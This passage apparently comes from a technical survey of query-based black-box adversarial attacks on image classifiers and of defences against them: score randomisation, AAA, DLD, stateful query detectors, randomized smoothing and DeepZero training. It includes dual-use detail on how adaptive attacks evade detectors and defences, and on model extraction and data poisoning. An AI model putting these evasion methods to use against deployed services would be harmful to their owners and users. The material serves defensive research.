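Hiding the gradient does not stop an attacker who only compares output values, but a defender can interfere with the comparison. Byun, Go and Kim (2021) observe in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that query-based attacks rely on each output corresponding exactly to the submitted image. Adding a little random noise to every incoming image breaks this correspondence.

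The effect on a two-sided finite difference is easy to calculate. Suppose the defender adds $\nu v_1$ to the first image and $\nu v_2$ to the second, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are fresh vectors of standard normal numbers. For small steps, the attacker measures

$$\frac{f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1)-f(x-\mu u+\nu v_2)}{2\mu}\approx u\cdot g+\frac{\nu}{2\mu}(v_1-v_2)\cdot g$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants, with typical size $\|g\|$. The second is an error of typical size $\nu\|g\|/(\sqrt2\,\mu)$. The damage to the attacker's estimate therefore depends on $\nu/\mu$, the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's step. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) has this dependence as its main theoretical result.

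The original NES attack used $\mu=0.001$. With noise of $\nu=0.01$, the error is about seven times as large as the slope, and averaging it down to the size of the slope takes about 50 repetitions. Increasing the step to $\mu=0.01$ reduces the error to 0.7 times the slope without repetition, although curvature then distorts the measurement more.

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested noise at this level on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The success rate of NES fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, and its average number of queries rose from 1,406 to 2,092. Square Attack's success rate fell further, from 100% to 85.9%. Doubling the noise reduced the success rates to 83.8% for NES and 75.5% for Square Attack, but also reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.1 percentage points.

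The likely reason for Square Attack's larger drop is that it compares each new score with the best one so far. Although its changes to the image are much bigger than the noise, noise can still make one image look unusually close to misclassification. The attack then keeps that image and its misleading score, and later images that are actually better may look worse. NES doesn't compare scores with a previous best, so its errors tend to cancel over many steps.

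Defenders can also add noise in the network's hidden layers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that this helps against both score-based and label-only attacks. Noise on the input or in the hidden layers can affect a label-only attack because it sometimes changes the label of an image near the decision boundary. For the same reason, it lowers accuracy somewhat.

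### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), from Dashtbani and colleagues, randomizes a classifier's confidence without changing its predicted label. For each query, RLS multiplies all the logits, the raw scores that are then converted to probabilities, by a new random positive number $m$. The highest-scoring class stays the same, so accuracy does not change.

Suppose a two-class model gives logits of 2 and 1, which correspond to a probability of 0.731 for the correct class. The attacker finds a slightly better image, with logits of 1.99 and 1.01 and a true probability of 0.727. If the defence happens to multiply the logits by $m=2$ for the first image and $m=3$ for the second, the attacker sees 0.881 and then 0.950, and rejects the improvement.

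On the same ResNet-50, drawing $m$ between 0.5 and 10 reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.6%, and widening the range to 0.5–1,000 reduced it to 48.5%. With the wider range, successful attacks took only 14 queries on average, which suggests that the search either succeeded almost at once or got stuck on a misleadingly good score.

An attacker who knows about the randomness can submit each image several times and average the answers. Dashtbani and colleagues tested this with Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They allowed 1,000 search steps, so averaging ten answers per step could take up to 10,000 queries. The table gives the attack's success rate.

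| Defence | One answer per step | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
| Noise in hidden layers | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Noise on the logits | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

RLS resists averaging best, especially with the wide range, but it gives ordinary users inaccurate confidence scores. In the two-class example, the model's true confidence is 73%, but with $m$ drawn between 0.5 and 1,000, it would report more than 99% in 99.6% of its answers. The defence then reveals little more than the label, and a service could achieve much the same by not returning scores. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that RLS suits applications where the label matters more than accurate confidence, and that enough repeated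 queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

### Scores that point the wrong way

*Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes AAA, a defence that alters a model's scores with an error that is the same every time, so attackers cannot remove it by averaging. AAA changes the margin between the top logit and the runner-up, which an attacker tries to push below zero. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau=6$ and reverses the order within each one. In the linear version, a true margin $l$ between 0 and 6 is reported as approximately $6-l$. An attacker who reduces the true margin from 5 to 4 therefore sees the reported margin rise from 1 to 2, and undoes the change. The reported margin stays positive, so the label does not change. AAA also adjusts the logits to keep the reported confidence close to the model's actual accuracy.

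Square Attack, using 2,500 queries and perturbations limited to 8/255, reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.8% to 0.1%. Under the same attack, accuracy was 80.6% with AAA, 67.4% with adversarial training and 49.2% with input noise.

An attacker can make progress against the linear version by searching in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues tested this, 100 queries reduced accuracy to 57.3%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary attack. They therefore proposed a second version that follows a sine curve. As the true margin falls from 6 to 0, the reported margin first falls, then rises from about 0.2 to 5.8 in the middle of the interval, then falls again. Each search direction therefore works for only part of the interval, and accuracy stayed above 76% against both.

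Two groups later broke the sine version by changing direction whenever progress stopped. Dashtbani and colleagues raised Square Attack's success against it from 45.8% to 81.4% on CIFAR-10, although the average successful attack took 2,946 queries instead of 115. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) found a similar weakness on ImageNet. The deception depends only on the true margin, and each smooth stretch of the curve can mislead an attacker in only one direction.

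Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), replaces the smooth curve with two broken lines. For a true margin $l$ between 0 and $\tau$, it reports one of two values:

$$\text{upper: } h\tau+(1-h)\,l \qquad\qquad \text{lower: } h\tau-h\,l$$

DLD divides the interval into thin slices that alternate between the two lines. With $\tau=6$, $h=0.3$ and the slices that Fu and colleagues used, DLD changes true margins of 5.0, 4.9 and 4.75 to 0.30, 5.23 and 0.375. The attacker's image gets steadily closer to misclassification, but both improvements look worse than the starting point. Reversing direction does not help, because the attacker cannot tell which line a reported value came from.

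Fu and colleagues prove a bound for a version that chooses the upper line at random with probability $p$. If the original margin is at least $\tau$ and no single step changes it by more than $\epsilon$, an ordinary random search succeeds with probability at most $p^{\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\rfloor}$, even with unlimited queries. For $p=0.5$, $\tau=6$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is 1 in 2,048. Square Attack did far better in their experiments, presumably because it takes larger steps and because many images start with smaller margins.

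The table gives the accuracy that remained after four versions of Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images that an undefended WideResNet-50 classified correctly. The attacks had an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries.

| Defence | Ordinary Square Attack | Most successful version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| AAA, sine | 52.4% | 36.8% |
| AAA, linear | 73.4% | 22.2% |
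| DLD | 72.3% | 60.9% |

DLD has the best result in the last column, but it was tested against a weak attack. The version of the attack that worked best against DLD sometimes accepts an image that seems worse, to avoid getting stuck. This version reduced the undefended model's accuracy only to 58.1%, whereas the ordinary attack reduced it to 1.6%. Most of DLD's 60.9% accuracy may therefore reflect the attack's inefficiency. The test included no attack that was both efficient and suited to the defence.

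### Gradient confusion

AAA and DLD change the scores without considering how they depend on the image. The defence in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* uses the model's own gradients, which the defender can compute and the attacker cannot. Let $f$ be the true difference between the top two probabilities, and $\tilde f$ the difference that the attacker sees. The defence looks for altered probabilities $\tilde y$ that solve, approximately,

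$$\min_{\tilde y}\ \nabla_x f\cdot\nabla_x\tilde f\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\tilde y-\hat y\|_1\le 0.5$$

where $\hat y$ holds the true probabilities. The aim is for the slope the attacker measures to point away from the true one. A final correction keeps the original top label, and the whole process adds about 15% to the model's running time.

With 1,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier, Square Attack succeeded on 99.4% of images without a defence, 80.5% with input noise, 47.3% with RLS, 43.4% with AAA and 30.7% with gradient confusion. Results on ImageNet were mixed. AAA protected a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) better than gradient confusion did, with Square Attack succeeding on 26.7% of images under AAA and 33.8% under gradient confusion.

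The researchers attribute the protection to the angle between the true and visible gradients. During Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, this angle averaged about 25° to 28°, compared with 8° to 10° for AAA. But a step along a gradient that is 27° off still makes 89% of the progress of a correct one. For random search, the researchers prove a lower bound on the share of wrong decisions, equal to the angle divided by 180° minus a correction for large steps. At 27°, this bound is at most 15%. These errors can accumulate, but they seem too small to explain why two-thirds of the attacks fail. The researchers also say the measurements do not establish the cause.

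They also tested two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer, one that averages repeated answers and one that reverses direction when progress stops. The more successful of the two reached 40.5% against AAA, 36.2% against RLS and 30.1% against gradient confusion. The comparison favours gradient confusion because the attacks target the weaknesses of the other two defences. Averaging doesn't help against gradient confusion, which always gives the same answer, and reversing direction is meant to escape a regular wave that gradient confusion doesn't have. Both attacks did worse against it than ordinary Square Attack, so its resistance to an attack designed specifically for it is still unknown.

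### Attackers who ignore the scores

RLS, AAA, DLD and gradient confusion all preserve the label, so they leave every adversarial example in place and label-only attacks work just as well as before. Chen and colleagues considered this a small risk because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries while score-based ones needed dozens. Dashtbani and colleagues made a similar argument.

Newer attacks have weakened that argument. With the same limit of 0.05, the label-only DPAttack fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on nearly every image within 1,000 queries. RLS with its wide range limited Square Attack to a 48.5% success rate on an ImageNet ResNet-50, even with 10,000 queries. An attacker facing RLS would therefore do better to ignore the scores. Any score-altering defence can be no stronger than the model's resistance to the best label-only attack, which is now low for undefended image classifiers.

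Altered scores can also mislead a tester. Chen and colleagues warn that AAA would raise a model's measured accuracy under AutoAttack "in an undesirable manner", since it does not improve robustness to an attacker with full access. To measure that robustness, a tester has to remove AAA and attack the original logits.

### Detecting the search itself

A service can look for signs of an attack in the queries it receives instead of changing its answers. Most query-based attacks submit many nearly identical images, which ordinary users seldom do. A stateful detector stores information about past queries and flags new ones that are too similar. The service can then refuse to answer or ban the account.

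An early design compared each query only with others from the same account, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading queries over many accounts. Blacklight, published in 2022, uses one database for all users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) explains that Blacklight rounds the pixel values coarsely and moves a fixed-length window along the image. It converts each window's contents into a hash, a short code that two windows share only if their contents match exactly. A sample of these codes forms the image's fingerprint, and Blacklight flags the image if enough of them are already in the database. The rounding removes most of the small differences between an attacker's queries, so their fingerprints overlap.

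Comparing codes is much faster than comparing whole images, but only approximate. Lee and colleagues showed that two images that look almost the same can share hardly any codes, and used this to complete a label-only attack without triggering Blacklight.

Attackers can also learn from a detector's refusals. In 2023, Ryan Feng and colleagues published OARS, an attack that uses refusals to estimate how different its queries need to be to avoid refusal, and adjusts its search accordingly. Ali, Azad and colleagues report in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that OARS exposed weaknesses in four detectors that researchers had considered secure, including Blacklight.

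Three newer detectors reportedly held OARS to a success rate of 0%. GWAD examines the changes from one query to the next instead of the images themselves. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) links similar queries into a graph and uses the graph's shape to detect attacks. AdvQDet compares images using a neural network trained to recognize slightly altered copies, and typically detects an attack by the third query. Ali and colleagues tested all three against other attacks.

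GWAD's original evaluation did not include an $\ell_\infty$ limit. With a limit of 0.05 on CIFAR-10, unmodified Square Attack succeeded on more than 99% of images, and GWAD flagged fewer than 1% of the queries. Against QPA, Square Attack succeeded on 1% of images under an $\ell_2$ limit and 32.5% under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. A version that changed more of the image at each step reached 59.5%, or 67.5% after four random restarts.

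AdvQDet was much harder to evade. OARS failed on every image, and ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 4.5%, always on the first query, before there was anything to detect. Ali and colleagues then designed an attack to keep the detector from linking successive queries. With changes limited to 0.05 and 700 queries per run, it succeeded on 21% of images in one run and 39% after nine restarts. It reached 75.5% after 21 restarts, but only with a limit of 0.09, almost twice that used in AdvQDet's original tests.

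Adding random cropping to AdvQDet reduced these rates to 11%, 21.5% and 49%. When the attacker adapted again and used up to 5,000 queries, the single-run success rate at the 0.05 limit rose from 11% to 17%. The combination did not stop the attack, but each further success required many more queries.

### False alarms

A detector that flags images similar to earlier ones will also flag harmless queries. Ali and colleagues tested AdvQDet on pictures of German traffic signs. It flagged 99.5% of the signs for a speed limit of 80 at one similarity threshold and 72.6% at a stricter one. For stop signs, which look less like other signs, the rates were 16.4% and 0.5%. These false alarms can be harmful because AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the stored label of the most similar earlier image. A driver-assistance system could submit a sign for 80 and receive the label for 30.

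Security cameras cause the same problem for Blacklight because consecutive frames share most of their background. Lee and colleagues mixed attack queries with ordinary photographs and camera stills. With its default settings on ImageNet, Blacklight detected 91% of the attack queries, but on average 42% of the queries it flagged were not attacks. Tuning it to avoid false alarms reduced that share to zero but also lowered the detection rate to 54%.

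Their alternative has two stages. The first groups similar queries, using a similarity check with a secret random component that makes the codes harder to evade. The second is a statistical test for a pattern in the scores over time. In an attack, each query builds on the results of earlier ones, so the score of the original class tends to drift downwards. The scores of unrelated camera frames should show no such pattern. On the ImageNet mixture, this method caught essentially all the attack queries, and 6% of the queries it flagged were not part of an attack. It raised no false alarms in a separate test on successive camera stills.

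Lee and colleagues also report that their detector withstands OARS. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the three detectors that Ali and colleagues defeated had also withstood OARS. Their detector took about 45 queries on average to identify an attack on ImageNet, and DPAttack often needs no more than that, so the fastest attacks may finish before a detector identifies them.

### Accounts, memory and attacks without queries

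A database shared across accounts prevents an attacker from hiding by switching accounts, but it can't grow indefinitely. AdvQDet needs about 95 gigabytes to store 100 queries from each of a million users. QPA clears its records every 24 hours. Its developers estimated that an attacker who had to start again after each reset would need 333 days on average. In tests by Ali and colleagues, however, five runs were enough for 67.5% of images, which would take five days at one run per reset.

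However, those runs continued after the detector flagged a query. A service that bans an account at the first alarm would make the attack much harder. In a single run, AdvQDet flagged about 41% of up to 700 queries, so the attacker could lose more than 280 accounts on one image. Such a strict rule is practical only if false alarms are very rare, and AdvQDet's results on traffic signs show that the false alarm rate depends heavily on what users submit.

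Stateful detectors offer no protection against an adversarial image made entirely on a substitute model, because the target receives only that image, with no similar queries before it. Djilani and colleagues found that adversarial training does help against such transfer attacks.

### Removing adversarial examples or raising their price

Adversarial training is the only defence in this section with good evidence that it removes adversarial examples. It changes the model's weights and therefore its decision boundary, so it helps against attackers with any kind of access. It also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. In tests by Chen and colleagues, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.1% to 66.3% on ImageNet.

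The other defences make adversarial examples harder to find, but score-altering defences add little to an attacker's costs. At Clarifai's old prices, the average successful attack on the sine version of AAA would cost about \$1, and defeating RLS by averaging ten answers would cost about \$6 per successful image. These costs might deter someone who wants to get thousands of images past a content filter, but not someone who needs only one. Detectors can hinder attackers more by making them use more accounts and wait longer, if the service acts on the alarms.

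A defender can combine AAA with adversarial training. When Chen and colleagues added AAA to their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack rose from 67.4% to 80.1%, with no further loss of accuracy on ordinary images. An attacker who gets around AAA still faces the adversarially trained model, whereas almost every image is vulnerable if the model was trained normally.

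## 2019–2023: training defences and small networks through queries

An attacker altering one image can stop as soon as the model mislabels it. In several other problems, one set of variables has to work for many inputs, so testing each candidate solution takes many queries.

### One set of variables for many inputs

A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier when the attacker adds it to almost any image. The variables are the entries of the pattern, $\delta$, so there are no more of them than in an attack on one image. But the function now averages the loss over $n$ images:

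$$F(\delta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i)$$

Each evaluation of $F$ takes $n$ queries. With 1,000 images, the NES attack's 100 evaluations per step would take 100,000 queries, and 100 such steps would cost about \$24,000 at Clarifai's old price. The attacker can use a small random batch of images at each step, but the choice of batch adds noise to the estimate. In their 2020 primer, Liu and colleagues describe ZO-SVRG, which reduces this noise by using occasional gradient estimates over the whole dataset to correct the batch estimates. The finished pattern works on new images without further queries.

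Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020), in *Transfer Learning Without Knowing*, used queries to make a hidden image classifier do a different job, such as detecting melanoma. Their method surrounds each medical image with a frame and adjusts the frame's pixel values, which are the same for every image. It also assigns several of the classifier's original labels to each diagnosis, so that "tabby cat", for example, can stand for "melanoma". The number of variables is again at most the size of one input, as *DeepZero* points out. With $q$ random directions and a batch of $m$ images, each step takes $(q+1)m$ queries. With 50 directions and 20 images, that is 1,020 queries per step, so 1,000 steps would cost about \$2,400 at Clarifai's price. After training, each new medical image takes one query.

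In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the training data so that the resulting model performs badly. The 2020 primer gives this as an example of a min-max problem, which can take the form

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{\theta}\ L(\theta,\ \text{training data altered by }\delta)$$

The attacker chooses the alteration $\delta$, and training then finds the weights $\theta$ that best fit the altered data. A zeroth-order (ZO) method alternates between a step on $\delta$ and a step on $\theta$, so it perturbs both the data and the weights. For $T$ steps with $b$ random directions each, Liu and colleagues list an error bound of order $1/T+d/b$ and a query total of order $b^2T$. More steps do not reduce the second term of the error bound, so $b$ has to grow with the dimension $d$.

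The proof also requires the inner problem to be strongly convex, which holds for some simple linear models but not for neural networks. It further assumes that the attacker can evaluate the loss at any chosen weights. An attacker who sees only finished models would need a full training run for every query.

Model stealing uses queries to train a copy of a hidden classifier. A thief with suitable images can train the copy on the classifier's labels without estimating gradients, as Papernot and colleagues did with their substitute. Without such images, the thief can train a second network, a generator, to invent inputs on which the copy and the original disagree. Training the generator requires the gradient of that disagreement with respect to each pixel of an invented image. Backpropagation supplies the copy's part of the gradient, and queries along random directions estimate the original's.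 *Data-Free Model Extraction* (Truong, Maini and colleagues, 2021) copied a CIFAR-10 classifier this way with 20 million queries, which would cost \$48,000 at Clarifai's price. The copy was 92% as accurate as the original.

### Training a denoiser in front of a hidden classifier

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, applied a similar mixture of queries and backpropagation to defence. They considered a defender who can query a classifier but cannot see or change its weights, which the owner might keep secret because attackers can use them to recover private training data. This defender cannot use adversarial training, but can put another network in front of the classifier to clean up each image.

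Their defence builds on randomized smoothing, which turns any classifier into a "smoothed" one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely affects the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a large majority. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how large a change the vote can withstand. In the form given by Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, the answer is guaranteed not to change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

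$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the most common label and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$, and the classifier labels noisy copies of a photograph "dog" 90% of the time and "cat" 10%. Then $\Phi^{-1}$ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so $R=0.32$. If "dog" is correct, the photograph counts towards certified accuracy at radius 0.25 but not at 0.5. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

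Ordinary classifiers often fail on noisy images, which leaves little to certify. Hadi Salman and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with denoised smoothing, which passes each noisy copy through a denoiser $D_\theta$ before classification. They trained the denoiser's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\|D_\theta(x+\delta)-x\|_2^2+\gamma\,\ell\big(f(D_\theta(x+\delta)),\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

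where $\delta$ is the noise. The first term measures how well the denoiser restores the image and does not involve the classifier $f$. The second measures how far the classifier's answer for the restored image differs from its answer for the original, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Its gradient depends on the inside of the classifier. When Salman and colleagues had no access to the classifier, they used substitute models.

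Zhang and colleagues used queries instead. Let $z=D_\theta(x+\delta)$ be the restored image. By the chain rule, the gradient of the second term is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell=\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_z\,\ell$$

The first factor is the effect of the denoiser's weights on each pixel of the restored image. Backpropagation can compute it exactly because the defender owns the denoiser. The defender estimates the second factor, the effect of each of those pixels on the loss, by perturbing $z$ and querying the classifier.

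Suppose the denoiser has one weight, $\theta$, and outputs two pixels with values $0.3\theta$ and $0.2\theta$. If the defender estimates from queries that the loss rises by 4 per unit of the first pixel and 6 per unit of the second, then it rises by $4\times0.3+6\times0.2=2.4$ per unit of $\theta$. A denoiser with a million weights would need no more queries, because the classifier would still receive only two pixels. To get the gradient without storing the effect of every weight on every pixel, the defender holds the estimated slopes fixed, multiplies them by the denoiser's outputs, adds up the results and backpropagates through the sum.

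### Shrinking the queried dimension with an autoencoder

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which is still a lot for a method that must estimate a new gradient for every training image. Zhang and colleagues therefore placed an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier and called the result ZO-AE-DS. The encoder compresses the restored image to 192 numbers, and the decoder expands them into an image for the classifier. The method treats the decoder and classifier as one black box and perturbs only the 192 numbers.

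The autoencoder first learns by ordinary backpropagation to reproduce images. The decoder then stays fixed while the denoiser and encoder train on the denoised-smoothing loss. The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-110 classifier on CIFAR-10. A radius of zero means no perturbation.

| Defence | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained for smoothing | 76.44 | 60.64 | 41.19 | 21.11 |
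| Denoiser, exact gradients | 71.80 | 51.74 | 30.22 | 11.87 |
| Denoiser and autoencoder, exact gradients | 75.97 | 59.12 | 38.50 | 18.18 |
| Denoiser, RGE with 192 directions | 44.81 | 19.16 | 5.06 | 0.30 |
| ZO-AE-DS, RGE with 192 directions | 63.13 | 45.69 | 27.84 | 10.89 |
| ZO-AE-DS, CGE | 72.23 | 54.87 | 35.50 | 16.37 |

The last three defences use about the same number of queries, so the gains at radius 0.25 (64/255) come from using them better. By the cosine formula given earlier, 192 random directions among 3,072 variables give a typical cosine of 0.24 with the true gradient. The same number of directions among the autoencoder's 192 variables gives 0.71, and the CGE recovers nearly the whole gradient there. With the autoencoder, 20 random directions give a cosine of about 0.31 and reached 29.57% at radius 0.25, more than 192 directions reached without it.

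The autoencoder also helps when exact gradients are available, raising certified accuracy from 51.74% to 59.12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that compression smooths the images further. Training the encoder also matters, as accuracy reached only 55.61% when they trained the denoiser alone. Part of the improvement in the black-box results is therefore probably unrelated to the number of variables.

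The method takes about 9.7 million queries per epoch, or pass through the 50,000 training images, and about 5.8 billion for the full schedule of 600 epochs. At Clarifai's price, those queries would cost \$14 million. An epoch took about 29 minutes on a single graphics card, so the full schedule would take about 12 days. Denoised smoothing with exact gradients took one minute per epoch. The method therefore makes most sense when the model's owner cooperates with the defender, or when the model runs on the defender's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave.

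Judging by the result of Truong and colleagues, a defender could also copy the classifier with less than 1% as many queries, then train the denoiser on the copy with exact gradients. In a comparison by Verma and colleagues, denoised smoothing with a substitute model reached 44.56% at radius 0.25, while their rerun of ZO-AE-DS reached 53.45%. Direct queries had some advantage, although a copy trained on the target's outputs might narrow the gap.

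Compression lowers accuracy more on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the autoencoder compressed each image from 150,528 values to 1,152. Certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 81.67% for a denoiser trained with exact gradients and no autoencoder. Adding the autoencoder lowered it to 63.40%, and replacing exact gradients with the CGE lowered it to 52.80%, so the autoencoder caused most of the drop.

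Zhang and colleagues also defended a network that reconstructs handwritten digits from incomplete measurements. An attack of $\ell_2$ size 1 raised the undefended network's root-mean-square error from 0.112 to 0.346. With ZO-AE-DS, the error under attack was 0.164, close to the 0.168 of denoised smoothing with exact gradients. However, ZO-AE-DS raised the error on clean inputs from 0.112 to 0.141. These results come from one kind of attack and carry no guarantee.

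### A different denoiser

Verma and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a UNet, a network that reduces an image to coarser versions and then enlarges it again, with connections that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. They tested the UNet with and without an autoencoder. Without one, their algorithm estimates the gradient by randomly perturbing the 3,072 values of the restored CIFAR-10 image.

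With 192 queries and no autoencoder, the UNet reached a certified accuracy of 58.92% at radius 0.25, compared with 18.12% for the earlier denoiser in their rerun. With an autoencoder and the CGE, it reached 61.32%, compared with 53.45% for ZO-AE-DS. Its advantage over ZO-AE-DS was larger on STL-10, whose images have nine times as many values as those in CIFAR-10. There the UNet reached 57.93% with an autoencoder and 47.83% without one, compared with 33.41% for ZO-AE-DS.

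The UNet may explain only part of the improvement, because Verma and colleagues also added two loss terms that encourage the classifier to respond similarly to restored and original images. Removing both terms from the version with the autoencoder lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 61.32% to 54.90%, barely above the result for ZO-AE-DS. The gain without an autoencoder is harder to explain, because the UNet scored within three percentage points of the same design trained with exact gradients even though the typical cosine of the gradient estimate is still only 0.24.

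### DeepZero: perturbing the weights themselves

In these defences, backpropagation still trains the denoiser, and queries are used only to estimate the part of the gradient that cannot be computed directly through the black-box classifier. *DeepZero* describes a way to train a whole network from random starting weights by perturbing the weights and using only forward passes.

The researchers first compared the two standard estimators on small convolutional networks, giving each estimator $d$ queries per step for a network with $d$ weights. The CGE came close to the accuracy of training with exact gradients, and the RGE did significantly worse. This fits the theory, since $d$ Gaussian directions partly overlap. The CGE was also faster. For 12,610 weights, one step took about 16 seconds with the CGE and 40 seconds with the RGE, which has to generate a random number for every weight at every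 query and then change all the weights.

Another advantage of the CGE is that it can skip weights, because each query measures the slope for just one. DeepZero typically skips 90% of the weights at each step. To decide how many to skip in each layer, it adapts a pruning method called GraSP, which gives every weight a score before training starts:

$$S=-\theta\odot(Hg),\qquad Hg\approx\frac{\nabla L(\theta+\mu g)-\nabla L(\theta)}{\mu}$$

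Here $g$ is the gradient, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product $Hg$ describes how the gradient changes as the weights move in the gradient's direction. Up to a constant, each score approximates how much the squared length of the gradient would change if its weight were set to zero. A longer gradient allows the loss to fall faster, so GraSP keeps the weights whose removal would shorten the gradient most.

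The original GraSP needs exact derivatives, but DeepZero replaces both gradients in the formula with RGEs that use 192 queries. The DeepZero paper tests the scores by removing 90% of the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and training the rest with exact gradients. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.08% with the estimated scores, 88.55% with exact scores and 86.55% with random pruning. With 270,000 weights, the estimated gradient typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.03 with the exact gradient, so individual scores are probably very noisy. Totals for a whole layer should be more reliable, and DeepZero uses the scores only to set the share of weights to perturb in each layer.

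DeepZero updates only a small random set of weights at each step and draws a new set at intervals, keeping each layer's share fixed. The result is still a full network. If DeepZero drew a new 10% of the weights at each of 50 epochs, the average weight would be active in five of them, and only about 0.5% of weights would never change. Choosing 10% once and training only those would be simplest, but it would give up much of the network's capacity. Recalculating the scores at every step would take too many queries.

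Two further techniques speed up the forward passes. Changing a weight in one layer does not affect the layers before it, so DeepZero stores their outputs and restarts each calculation at the changed layer. This feature reuse roughly halved the training time. The queries for different weights are also independent, so several processors can share them. In tests, speed rose in proportion to the number of graphics cards. Sharing the queries does not require a larger batch of images, as the usual way of dividing training among processors can. Larger batches can reduce accuracy.

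### DeepZero's results on CIFAR-10

DeepZero trained ResNet-20 to 86.94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which the paper describes as the best result for gradient-free training at the time. Training with exact gradients reached about 92.7%, even after pruning removed 10% of the weights. The paper also says that DeepZero outperformed networks that had at least 90% of their weights pruned before being trained with exact gradients, but its appendix lists 88.55% for such a network at 90% pruning, higher than DeepZero's result.

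At 90% sparsity, each DeepZero training step takes about 27,000 forward passes, one for each active weight. Over 50 epochs, the network processes about 68 billion images, before any savings from feature reuse. Training with exact gradients for the same number of epochs would process 2.5 million images forwards and backwards. With batches of 512 images, DeepZero took an hour per epoch on four graphics cards, or about 50 hours in total.

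DeepZero was more accurate than pattern search, which changes weights without estimating a gradient, on every training set tested except the smallest, which had 100 images. Another method, Align-ada, avoids backpropagation but needs access to the network's internal calculations. On an eight-layer network with 64 channels per layer, DeepZero reached 64.1% accuracy and Align-ada 49.9%, but DeepZero took 28 hours and Align-ada about half an hour.

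DeepZero compares less favourably with Align-ada when their running times are similar. It took 4.3 hours to reach 57.7% with 32 channels, while Align-ada took 4.6 hours to reach 58.0% with 512. Doubling the channels from 32 to 64 made DeepZero more than six times slower. This is roughly as expected, because the number of weights, and therefore of queries, grows about fourfold, and each query also takes longer.

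### DeepZero as a defence and as a simulator's corrector

The developers also used DeepZero to train a denoiser for a hidden ResNet-50 classifier on ten ImageNet classes. They first used ordinary backpropagation to train the denoiser to restore noisy images, without using the classifier. They then calculated the pruning scores and found that nearly all the weights worth keeping were in the first and last layers, so they perturbed only weights in the last layer. They used 1,152 queries per gradient estimate, as many as ZO-AE-DS. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

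| Radius | Denoiser, exact gradients | ZO-AE-DS | DeepZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.33 | 63.60 | 86.02 |
| 0.25 | 81.67 | 52.80 | 76.61 |
| 0.50 | 68.87 | 43.13 | 61.80 |
| 0.75 | 49.80 | 32.73 | 43.05 |

DeepZero needs no autoencoder, so the classifier receives images at full quality. This probably explains most of its advantage, given how much the autoencoder lowered accuracy even with exact gradients. The comparison omits the denoiser before its last layer was adjusted, so it is unclear how much the queries improved the results. The certified radii are also small. The average $\ell_2$ change in SimBA's attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 3.98, more than five times the largest radius in the table.

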